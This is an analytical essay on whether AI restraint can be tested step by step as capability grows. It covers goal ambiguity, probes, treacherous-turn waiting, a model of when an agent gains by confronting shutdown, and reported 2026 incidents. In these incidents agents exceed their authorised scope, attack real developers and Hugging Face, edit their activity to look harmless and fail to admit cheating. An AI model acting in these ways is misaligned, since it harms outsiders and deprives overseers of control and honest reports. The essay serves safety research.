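The main theorem follows from a more general result that also covers the fundraising agent. Two goals are ambiguous if the same behaviour is best for both under every condition available in training. With a ceiling of 60, "raise as much as possible" and "raise 100" are ambiguous. When goals are ambiguous, a training method that does not favour one capable agent over another may produce one that pursues the wrong goal under other conditions.

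The theorem shows only what may happen. It assumes that training is indifferent between the possible AIs, but real training methods have an inductive bias, and the theorem doesn't show which AI they favour. It also assumes a perfectly capable AI, which no real system is. But the assumption of shared variables makes the developers' task easier than it really is, since an advanced AI might use concepts that people lack.

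The theorem does not cover feedback based on a model's internals, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as a subject for future work. But a similar ambiguity can affect a probe. Suppose a developer trains a probe for truth on statements she can check. On those statements, what is true and what people would believe coincide, so the probe may learn either one. To tell which it learned, she would need statements on which the two differ, and some other way to find out whether those statements are true.

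### Limits that have left no mark

The planted objectives and refusals described above had all affected what the models did, or had at least appeared in their training material. A bound that an agent has never reached may not have affected its behavior at all. If the agent trained under a ceiling of 60, its network may not contain a stopping point of 100. Its behavior with 500 available might depend on how its calculations happen to extend to larger sums, and its activations at 60 might not show anything like a decision about what to do with 500.

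A model's disposition may be visible only in the situations that bring it out. Gurnee and colleagues also studied a model that had learned to cheat at programming. The lens showed "secretly" and "trick" on ordinary programming requests, but no such sign on other kinds of request. The lens also covers only part of what a model computes. According to Anthropic, when researchers suppressed the activity that the lens reads, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but lost its more complex reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues accept that a well-practised form of misconduct might bypass this activity.

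The instruction to raise 100 may still have a detectable effect on the agent's internals. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to count to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. A developer could check whether similar words appear when the fundraising agent has raised 50. If they do, the agent is probably measuring its progress against 100 and not just taking whatever is available.

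Such a reading could provide evidence that the agent's behaviour doesn't. Suppose "halfway" appears at 50 in 70% of agents that would stop at 100 and in 30% of those that wouldn't. A developer who was 50% confident that her agent would stop at 100 would become 70% confident on finding it, even if the agent had never raised more than 60. Ordinary runs would leave her at 50%, however many she observed. To estimate the two rates, she would have to take readings from many agents and then raise their ceilings in a test account to see which ones stop at 100. The reading would show that 100 matters to the agent, but not how large a gain would lead it to go further.

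She would also have to repeat the work whenever the agent changed. Gurnee and colleagues compared a model before and after it was trained as an assistant. They gave both versions a message from someone who had taken a dangerous dose of a painkiller and no longer felt pain. Partway through the message, the lens showed "pain" and "feels" in the earlier version but "unsafe" and "dangerous" in the later one. A much more capable successor is likely to differ too, which is why If Anyone Builds It objects to relying on readings from a weaker system.

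That objection is weaker when an agent gains power by getting a password, because its weights stay the same. A probe that worked before should still work, at least on familiar kinds of text. If the agent doesn't use the password, the log of its actions can't show whether it noticed what the password would let it do, but its activations as it read the password may.

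## Can restraint be tested step by step as capability grows?

The gradualist answer to the untested-regime argument is that if power grows in small steps, an agent can break each bound only slightly at first, so failures appear while people can still correct them. Suppose a developer raises the fundraising agent's ceiling from 60 to 500 in steps of 10 units. At 110, an agent with no bound overshoots by 10 units. The developer returns the money and retrains the agent before raising the ceiling again.

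The table shows when each kind of agent would first go past 100.

| Agent | Ceiling at the first failure | Amount past 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No bound | 110 | 10 |
| Reluctance worth 35 units | 140 | 40 |
| Reluctance worth 305 units | 410 | 310 |
| Waiting | Any at which nobody can take the money back | All it can get |
| Goal bounded at 100 | None | 0 |

A single jump to 500 would have caused a loss of 400 units with any of the first three agents. Small steps limit how far the gain exceeds the agent's reluctance when it first gives way, but they don't guarantee that this first failure will be small, because a stronger reluctance makes it later and larger.

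### Two versions of the case

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the gradualist position from the economist Robin Hanson to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who revived it in a 2018 post. Christiano applies it to testing in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepts that people must get alignment right on the first "critical" try, but thinks they can learn from earlier tries. He argues that no foreseeable way of building AI requires good behaviour to survive one drastic leap from low intelligence to high, and that developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases.

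He also doubts that AIs would hide what they can do until they are ready to strike. Training rewards impressive work, so it selects against any AI that holds back. By the time an AI can build molecular nanotechnology, people should already have seen one do something slightly less impressive.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes a similar case in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. He expects AIs to match one leading computer-security expert, then a leading team, then the best-equipped state, with time between these levels to study what goes wrong. In the book's story, an alignment method works one day and fails completely after one more 16-hour training run, which he does not believe would happen. He argues that after developers have dealt with a series of problems, the next one should resemble the last.

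Neither Christiano nor Barak predicts success. Christiano thinks an abrupt AI coup is quite possible. Barak thinks that if people fail, they will have had many chances and missed them all, with the harm growing each time.

### What ten passes are worth

Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough value for a record of passed steps. It assumes that every step has the same unknown chance of a pass, *θ*, and starts by treating all values of *θ* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* passes and no failures, the chance of passing the next *m* steps is

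∫*θ*ⁿ⁺ᵐ d*θ* / ∫*θ*ⁿ d*θ* = (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1.

Suppose an agent's capability has doubled ten times and the agent has passed a test of restraint after each doubling. The chance that it passes the next test is 11/12, or about 92%. The chance that it passes all of the next ten is 11/21, or about 52%. For 90% confidence in ten more passes, the developer would first need to see 89 passes in a row.

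Testing more often barely changes this. If she had tested the agent ten times per doubling, she would have 100 passes, and the chance of another 100 in a row would be 101/201, still about 50%. However often she tests, a clean record supports only roughly even odds that the agent will pass every test over the same amount of growth again.

Under Laplace's rule, the chance of failing the next step after *n* passes is 1/(*n* + 2). This shrinks too slowly to stop the chance of passing every step from falling to zero as the number of steps grows without limit. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* makes the related point that the first critical try will be followed by a second and a third, so the chance of failure has to shrink quickly from one try to the next.

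A developer who starts out more confident that the agent will pass ends up with a higher estimate. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent has a strict bound and will never fail, and applies Laplace's rule otherwise, then after ten passes she should be 96% confident that it will pass the next ten.

Both calculations assume that the steps are alike and that each one tests the bound. If the bound first constrained the system at the ninth doubling, the first eight passes are no evidence that it holds. With only two relevant passes, Laplace's rule gives a 75% chance of passing the next test and a 23% chance of passing all of the next ten.

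### Steps that are larger than they look

A developer can measure a step in capability only on the scales she has chosen. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) represents an AI's capability as a vector, with one number for each ability. A small rise in one number can give the AI a dangerous combination of abilities. For example, an agent that can already write a convincing payment order and knows which clerk approves them may need only slightly better voice imitation to move the donors' money, but the developer's tests would record just a modest improvement in speech.

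A step may also happen outside the model. Many agents may together have an option that none of them has alone. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as, roughly, the ability to disempower all humans by trying, and distinguishes four ways that AIs could come to have one:

- one agent could succeed by itself
- a group could succeed by coordinating
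- a group could succeed without coordinating, if its members all sought power within a short period
- the same could happen over a long period

He thinks people should try to ensure that no single agent ever has this advantage. The second and third kinds are harder to prevent, because people may need powerful AIs to guard against other powerful AIs, and the guards add to AIs' combined power. The fourth gives people more time to notice and correct each attempt. A firm that tests each new model in isolation could miss the point at which additional copies of it, or a competitor's product, give the whole group the option.

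Distinct steps may also be hard to find. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Barak expects continuous improvement of a "jagged frontier", with some skills far ahead of others. He doubts there will be a buffer between the arrival of AIs that are expert scientists and the wide use of AI agents where the stakes are high. Continuous growth only partly supports the case for step-by-step testing, because it makes sudden jumps less likely but also removes the natural places to stop and test.

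### Options with no small version

An agent can overshoot by 10 units before it overshoots by 400, but taking over the world has no small, harmless version that would come first. Yudkowsky argues that nobody can test lethal levels of superintelligence in a nonlethal way, which is the same problem as in the example of the con man and the five-dollar bills.

Gradual growth doesn't remove this difficulty. Suppose an AI's chance of a successful takeover rises over four generations from 0.1% to 1%, 10% and 90%, and that it would attempt one only if the chance were above 50%. Its behaviour would change abruptly in the fourth generation. In the discussion under Barak's essay, one commenter describes current methods as continuous in the probability of failure but not in its size. Another says that even if failures progress smoothly from ones people can learn from to ones that kill the observer, people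 still have to generalise from the first kind to the second.

Barak replies that a takeover requires many abilities, such as hacking and designing weapons, which AIs will gain at different times. It also requires tendencies that show up in lesser acts, such as resisting correction and pursuing goals covertly. AIs can do a great deal of harm before they can take over, so he expects a misaligned AI to do some of that harm.

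Testing restraint step by step works well for an AI that wants things it can get in small amounts. An AI that wants money, for example, will probably take some when it can. The tests are less informative if the AI values small gains little compared with the risk of exposure, because the developer then sees only refusals, which don't show whether the AI would also refuse a larger gain.

The lack of a trial run is less alarming when failure is very unlikely. Carlsmith points out that a first sip from a bottle of water is a critical try if the water might be poisoned, but poison is so unlikely that nobody worries. He adds that the first critical try on AI may pass without anybody recognising it. Developers therefore need to make failure unlikely before they reach that point.

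### A system that fails no early test

An AI that is waiting until it can no longer be corrected will pass the test at every step before then, so ten passes are no evidence of whether it is waiting. Christiano's point about selection has less force here, because training penalises an AI that scores badly by hiding its ability, but not one that performs very well and hides only what it means to do later. He grants this elsewhere in the same essay, writing that a wide range of motives would lead a sufficiently capable AI to score well in training in order to preserve its influence.

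His answer is that researchers can study deception itself in advance. If they solve it, they can go on to study the other problems, which would otherwise stay hidden. A commenter on Barak's essay describes when this would be hard. Suppose all schemers above some capability level X can reliably wait undetected, and AIs can take over only at a much higher level Y. Researchers can study schemers below X, but their methods have to keep working up to Y. The schemers they catch may also be unrepresentative, because they are the ones that hide badly.

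Barak finds such complete concealment implausible. He takes up the comparison of an AI to a man being tested as a mock dictator, and imagines the man gaining real power, first as a mayor, then as a provincial governor, then as a national ruler. The man would have to hide his aims perfectly at every stage while still making mistakes at everything else. Wide use of an AI makes concealment harder. If an agent betrays its intentions in one task out of 10,000, a million tasks will produce about 100 slips. People would still have to look for these slips and be able to recognise them, and Barak admits that they might explain such failures away.

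### Why some systems might act early

Waiting is also risky for an AI, because developers often retrain and replace models. By the time a better moment to act comes, the AI may no longer exist or its goals may have changed.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a simpler choice. An agent earns a reward *r* in each period, and people shut it down with probability *p* per period. It can pay a one-time cost *C* to end their control, after which it collects *r* forever. Each period's reward counts for a fraction γ of the one before. If we count rewards from the next period on, and write *s* for γ(1 − *p*), the two options are worth

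never confronting: *r* × *s* / (1 − *s*)

confronting now: *r* × γ / (1 − γ) − *C*.

Suppose *r* is 1 and γ is 0.99. If *p* is 1%, never confronting people is worth about 49 and confronting them is worth 99 − *C*, so an agent with no other objection confronts them if *C* is below about 50. If *p* is 0.1%, it does so only if *C* is below about 9. A greater threat of shutdown therefore makes confrontation more attractive.

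In this model, confrontation always works, which leaves out the reason to wait. Suppose an AI would have a 10% chance of success now and a 90% chance four generations later, and cares only about success. If its goals have a 50% chance of surviving each generation change, waiting succeeds 0.9 × 0.5⁴, or about 6%, of the time, so the AI does better to act now. Nine in ten such attempts would fail, and each failure would warn people. If its goals have a 90% chance of surviving each change, waiting succeeds about 59% of the time, so the AI does better to wait, and people get no warning from failed early attempts.

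Early systems may also attempt a takeover because they reason poorly. An AI that is barely capable of one may misjudge its chances, or may never have learned to compare them with those of a later version. Its attempt would then warn people, even if waiting were the better strategy for the AI.

Several things weaken this hope. A commenter on Barak's essay asks what happens if scheming AIs are perfectly allied, so that each is content for a successor to take over and loses nothing by being replaced. Training also makes the surviving AIs more likely to be patient, because it removes those that gamble on a poor chance and get caught. An AI that expects to be replaced can also try something less conspicuous than a takeover, such as bargaining or persuading people to keep it. And an early attempt may not be small, because, as Carlsmith notes, one AI's visible bid for power could lead others to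 join in.

Early warning is therefore more likely than the treacherous turn alone would suggest, but the absence of a warning is only weak evidence that an AI isn't waiting. Suppose 30% of waiting AIs would act early and be caught. A developer who initially thought there was a 20% chance that her AI was waiting would still think the chance was about 15% after a period with no warning.

### Correcting what a test reveals

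The gradualist case also depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose the fundraising agent takes 110 units at a ceiling of 110, and the developer trains it on that case until it stops at 100. The agent may have learned to want no more than 100, or it may have learned to stop at 100 only when the ledger looks as it did in training. Repeating the test can't show which it learned, because the agent would stop at 100 either way.

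She can do better by collecting many different situations in which the agent overshoots, training on half of them and testing on the rest. Suppose the agent always passes the test if training removed the tendency, but passes 30% of the time if training removed only its visible form. If she was 50% confident that the tendency was gone, a pass raises her confidence to 77%. The held-back cases lose their value as a test once she trains on them too, and they can't include options she is unable to offer.

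A fix can also close one route without removing the system's reason for using it. In June 2026, OpenAI shut down a channel its agents were using to communicate during a test, but didn't work out what was happening. In July, the agents found a better channel.

Retraining also makes it unclear how much of the agent's earlier record still applies. If the developer treats the corrected agent as the old one, with ten passes and one failure, Laplace's rule gives an 11/13 chance, about 85%, of passing the next step. If she treats it as a new agent with no record, the chance is 50%. The 50% estimate is too low if the fix changed little else, and the 85% estimate is too high if the agent learned what she was looking for.

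Correction also requires a system that still accepts it. Yudkowsky gives the example of the Viking 1 lander, which engineers had built to receive software updates from Earth. In 1982, an update meant to protect its battery overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, so it could receive no more updates. An AI that learns to resist retraining would deliberately prevent further correction, so such a failure calls for a halt even if the harm so far is trivial.

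### Small steps, tests and stopping

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* sets out conditions under which a stepwise method would work. Its proposal is to give an AI the objective of pressing a shutdown button that lies outside an inner sandbox, so that an AI able to break out would switch itself off and reveal its ability. The paper's informal theorem is that people would then never create an AI with a given set of dangerous abilities, provided that:

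- they anticipated all the dangerous abilities when they built the sandbox
- capability never made a large sudden jump
- an AI able to escape did so at once and pressed the button
- people immediately stopped creating stronger AIs when it did

The third condition is that the AI acts early instead of waiting. This design tries to secure it by making early escape the AI's goal, but that requires training to have given the AI exactly this goal. The fourth condition concerns people rather than AI, and the paper acknowledges that they might push ahead even after a shutdown.

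Steps also have to be slow compared with the work of studying and repairing failures. Yudkowsky's example is the German invasion of France in 1940. Battalions crossed the border one after another, in a perfectly continuous process, but France had no time to rebuild its Maginot Line of forts between the first and the second. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses this as a gap,

*G*(*t*) = *C*(AI) − *C*(control),

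between AI's capability and people's capacity to control it at time *t*. If the first grows faster than the second, the gap widens, however smooth the growth. The paper adds that a widening gap need not be a dangerous one, and that AI could also improve the tools for testing and defence. Barak, in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), expects AI to help with alignment research but not to replace the repeated rounds of experiment it needs, while companies keep deploying AI where the stakes are higher.

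Someone must also decide what counts as a pass. A commenter on Barak's essay would want models to score close to zero on failures within their present abilities, such as lying in their reasoning or deleting whole codebases, before anyone advances the frontier. This rule is demanding, but developers can apply it now because it covers acts their models can already perform.

Developers' safety policies also proceed in steps, with models tested at intervals against capability thresholds, and Google DeepMind's alert thresholds rely on the steps between tests being small. But misbehavior and crossing a capability threshold can each happen without the other, and developers usually respond to a crossing by adding precautions, which is weaker than stopping. Under an early outline of such policies, the developer would pause training and development until it had properly mitigated the risk, though the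 outline said it was too early to know which mitigations work or how to be sure that a risk has gone.

Stepwise testing needs a rule that if restraint fails at any level of ability, the next increase must wait until somebody understands the failure. Commercial pressure works against such a rule. Christiano expects that companies will be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. Not everyone will agree on what a failure means, either. In a comment on Arbital, Yudkowsky (2016) worried that tests might not be able to settle the dispute before the critical stage. If a simple system behaved badly, an optimist could say that greater predictive power would fix it, and Yudkowsky could reply that the world might end first.

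## What have agents done once they were able to exceed their limits?

Researchers can now examine cases in which agents had the chance to exceed a limit. A few experiments test a point of "enough", such as a target for some quantity. The incidents and tests of 2026 concern scope, meaning what an agent may do, and to whom, while it carries out a task. A scope limit constrains an agent when exceeding it would help the agent finish its task. These cases therefore show whether agents keep to their permitted means, but they provide little evidence of how much an agent would want if it had more power.

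### Keeping a quantity at a target

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024. In the simplest task, a model had to keep one quantity close to a target for 100 steps. At each step it chose how much to add, while random changes pushed the quantity up or down. Another task had two independent quantities, each with a target of 100. The researchers ran every task ten times with each model.

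Both models largely succeeded when they had one target. With two, both sometimes drove one quantity far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities near 100 for about 40 steps, then kept adding to one of them, which finished 227 above its target. In another, it increased the amount it added from 15 units a step to 325, and the quantity finished 10,978 above its target. The researchers chose these runs to illustrate the failures and did not report overall failure rates.

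In another task, more was always better but each extra unit was worth less, so the best plan was to keep two totals balanced. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began by dividing ten units per step between the two totals. From step 11 on, it added all ten to the same total each time, and the totals ended at 1,076 and 154. A hint about balance improved the results but did not prevent every failure.

The two-target task gave the models no reason to overshoot, so they were not giving in to a temptation. They could have overshot from the first step, so inability does not explain their early good behaviour, and there is no sign that they were deterred or waiting. They seem to have followed the target for a while and then stopped. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several possible causes, including that a model may start to continue the pattern of its own recent actions instead of returning to its instructions,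 or that it may fall back on maximising when it is unsure. One version of the *BioBlue* abstract favours the first explanation, but leaves open why this happens only when there are several objectives.

An agent can therefore have a real limit and later stop keeping to it, even without gaining power. A fundraising agent might stop at 100 in each of its first 30 campaigns, then exceed 100 in the next ten. A developer who tested it for only 20 campaigns would miss the change.

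### When the agent loses sight of the limit

An agent on a long task produces more text than its model can take in at once, so its software replaces older text with a summary. The summary may keep the goal but leave out what the agent must not do. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with five models in 1,800 simulated runs, covering 16 kinds of work such as sorting email, issuing refunds and managing databases. It varied whether the agent could still see its limits and whether the software offered a forbidden action that would work. The agent always had a permitted way to finish. The study counted a violation only if the agent changed something outside itself.

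| Could the agent see its limits? | Was a forbidden action available? | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% |
| No | No | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 9% |
| No | Yes | 55% |

Each row covers 300 runs. The zeros follow from the design, since an agent cannot take an action that isn't available, but this is exactly the situation in the weak regime. Half of the 600 runs without violations came from agents that could no longer see their limits, and their violation record was the same as that of the other half. The two groups' records differed only when the forbidden action became available.

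In ten further kinds of work, all with an urgent deadline or similar pressure, agents that could not see their limits broke them in 62% of 250 runs. With the limits restored, the same tasks produced no violations in 250 runs. Summarising alone did not cause violations. In four of these kinds of work, agents never broke the limits when the summary included them, but broke them 87% of the time when it left them out. Pressure had a smaller effect. In the original six kinds of work, it raised the violation rate from 49% to 61% when limits were missing and a forbidden action was available.

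In one task, an agent had to prepare to undo a faulty software release and then wait for the release owner's approval. The summary omitted the need for approval, and the agent undid the release by itself in all 25 runs.

An agent that cannot see a limit is not overriding it, so these violations are poor evidence that the agents wanted more than their instructions allowed. They do show that the agents' restraint depended mostly on a few lines of text, and much less on a habit of checking before a drastic act. Some models had more of that habit than others. When they could not see their limits, Hy4-preview still finished safely in 70% of runs and MiniMax M2.7 in 8%. The 9% figure is more troubling than its size suggests, because the agents in those 28 runs could see their limits.

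### One hundred and twenty-two runs in July

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on two simulated computer networks. Each agent had to solve a security challenge inside the simulation. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs also took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet.

| Model | Runs | Runs with a violation | Unsanctioned actions |
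|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI adds that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on somebody being alert.

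The conditions were unusual. AISI switched off the developers' *classifiers*, filters that block dangerous requests, and allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed without leaving the intended scope. But AISI says this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents left the intended scope even though they had everything they needed.

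It is also unclear how far the agents knew they were breaking a rule. OpenAI points out that the prompt said which networks were in scope and named several systems that were not, but did not tell the agents what they could do on the open internet. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Mythos 5 mistook two unconnected developers for legitimate targets. AISI cannot yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Confusion about scope explains the attempt on the software project less well, though. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, so it was evidently considering how people would react, even if it believed the exchange was part of the test.

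AISI had also given earlier models internet access. It had judged the risk acceptable, and it admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. It says that, until then, it had not been clear that models with safety training needed to be told to leave outsiders alone. According to the untested-regime argument, this inference from the earlier models' record is unsafe. Those models most likely could not have carried out such a plan or did not think of one. Their record may also be worse than it looked, and AISI is now checking past tests for similar behaviour that it may have missed.

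Agents stayed within scope in the other 112 runs (92%), despite having open internet access and no filters. The five models with no violations had 44 runs between them, which is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 8%. How much a clean run shows about restraint also depends on what happened in it. An agent that solved the challenge by the intended route had no reason to go out of scope, so the run didn't test its restraint.

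The violations were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had set up. Mythos 5's rate of 9 runs in 43 may therefore overstate how often it would start such behaviour without help. AISI has since examined the causes in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which analyses the model's reasoning and adds 100 simulated scenarios to measure how often models attack people unconnected to their task.

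Less dramatic violations are more widespread. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that AISI also found in July that every model it tested sometimes cheated on cybersecurity tests by taking an action that was out of scope or explicitly forbidden. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When questioned afterwards, models often failed to admit it, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Their answers suggest that many of these agents either did not consider the limit important or would not say that they did.

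### Hundreds of agents and one target

In the largest incident of that month, agents broke out of one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests and breached Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). METR investigated and published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which discusses the investigation, describes agents with an impossible task looking for a way out.

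About 58% of the agents took part, but these 700 cases can't be counted as separate decisions to break a limit, because the agents could read one another's messages. A few may have found the route and the rest followed it. The 500 or so that did not take part showed restraint only if they knew about the attack and could have joined.

The incident fits inability and unawareness better than the other explanations of past good behaviour. An agent working alone may not have thought of the attack or had time to carry it out, whereas the group could divide the work and share what it learned. Good behaviour by agents tested one at a time would therefore have been weak evidence of how they would behave together. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test's scoring program worked, which suggests that the agents were pursuing their assigned task too far. An agent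 behaving well only until it had a chance at lasting power would have had little reason to reveal itself for a test score.

Other agents gained new options by accident. Help Net Security reports that Claude models entered the systems of three organisations during Anthropic's own tests, because a configuration error had left a test environment connected to the internet. The error gave the models more options without changing their weights, as handing them a password would have done. But the models may have thought everything within reach was part of the exercise, and if so, they broke a limit without knowing it.

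### Less restrained, or only more able?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, in September 2026. AISI tested it before release in simulations modelled on the summer's incidents, again with the classifiers off. The test gave a model a difficult security challenge and measured whether it would go outside the task's scope by carrying out a *supply-chain attack*, which reaches its target by tampering with software the target relies on. According to Help Net Security, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, while the older GPT-5.5 never did.

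A completed attack requires both willingness and skill, so these rates alone cannot separate the two. The observed rates for Astra and Sol could arise if both models attempted an attack in 40% of runs, but Astra succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Sol in 16%. Astra would then be as restrained as Sol but better at attacks. GPT-5.5's lack of completed attacks also doesn't show whether it was unwilling to attack or not skilled enough to succeed.

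Astra is more skilled than Sol at completing attacks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later AISI test on a well-defended simulated network. Astra took control of the network in every completed run, while Sol never did. But this difference in skill may not account for the whole gap in September. AISI's report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), finds that Astra also had a higher overall rate of unsanctioned actions than Sol or GPT-5.5. This comparison still does not isolate willingness, because a model has to think of an attack and judge that it might work before it begins one.

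Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automatic. Its reluctance looks limited, since a vague reply was enough to overcome it in those runs. AISI also tried more explicit instructions that limited the task to named local systems. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets, so an unclear scope cannot explain every case. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the model justified its actions by arguing that the attack was harmless or that nothing prohibited it.

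AISI believes Astra may have behaved this way in some cases because it recognised that it was in a simulation. A model that thinks nobody can be hurt may ignore a rule it would follow elsewhere. AISI still considers the behaviour concerning, and the July incidents show that models can act this way on the live internet.

In OpenAI's own tests, however, Astra exceeded its limits less often than Sol. After the Hugging Face incident, the company built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its assigned scope. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, quotes the rates as 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra. OpenAI also reports that in realistic browsing and office work, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful steps such as making unauthorised payments or getting around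 controls.

| Test | What it measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, September | Completed an out-of-scope attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI, after the July incident | Went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| AISI, December | Took control of a well-defended network, as instructed | 0% | 100% |

Astra is more skilled than Sol, yet it did no worse in OpenAI's test and no better in AISI's, so neither greater skill nor better behavior alone explains both results. One possible explanation is that OpenAI corrected the kind of failure it had already seen, and the correction carried over only partly to a different kind. Nobody has tested this directly, and other differences between the two tests could be responsible. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in its own result. AISI concludes from its work that past incidents help show what to test for, but that spotting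 failures no earlier model has shown remains an unsolved problem.

Astra is therefore clearly more capable than Sol, but it was less restrained only in some situations. The comparison also provides little evidence about deterrence or waiting, since a deterred agent or a waiting one could have passed all these tests.

Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico also links the decision to unsanctioned behaviour of the kind AISI had found. Without a published failure rate, nobody outside the company can tell whether GPT-6.1 was worse than its predecessor or whether OpenAI had begun to apply a stricter standard. Either way, OpenAI found a failure of restraint before release and held the model back,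 as the gradualist argument requires.

By December, AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra on the same well-defended network. It also succeeded in every completed run, with a median time of 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Taking control of the network was the assigned task, so the result demonstrates the new model's capability but doesn't show whether it would have stayed in scope.
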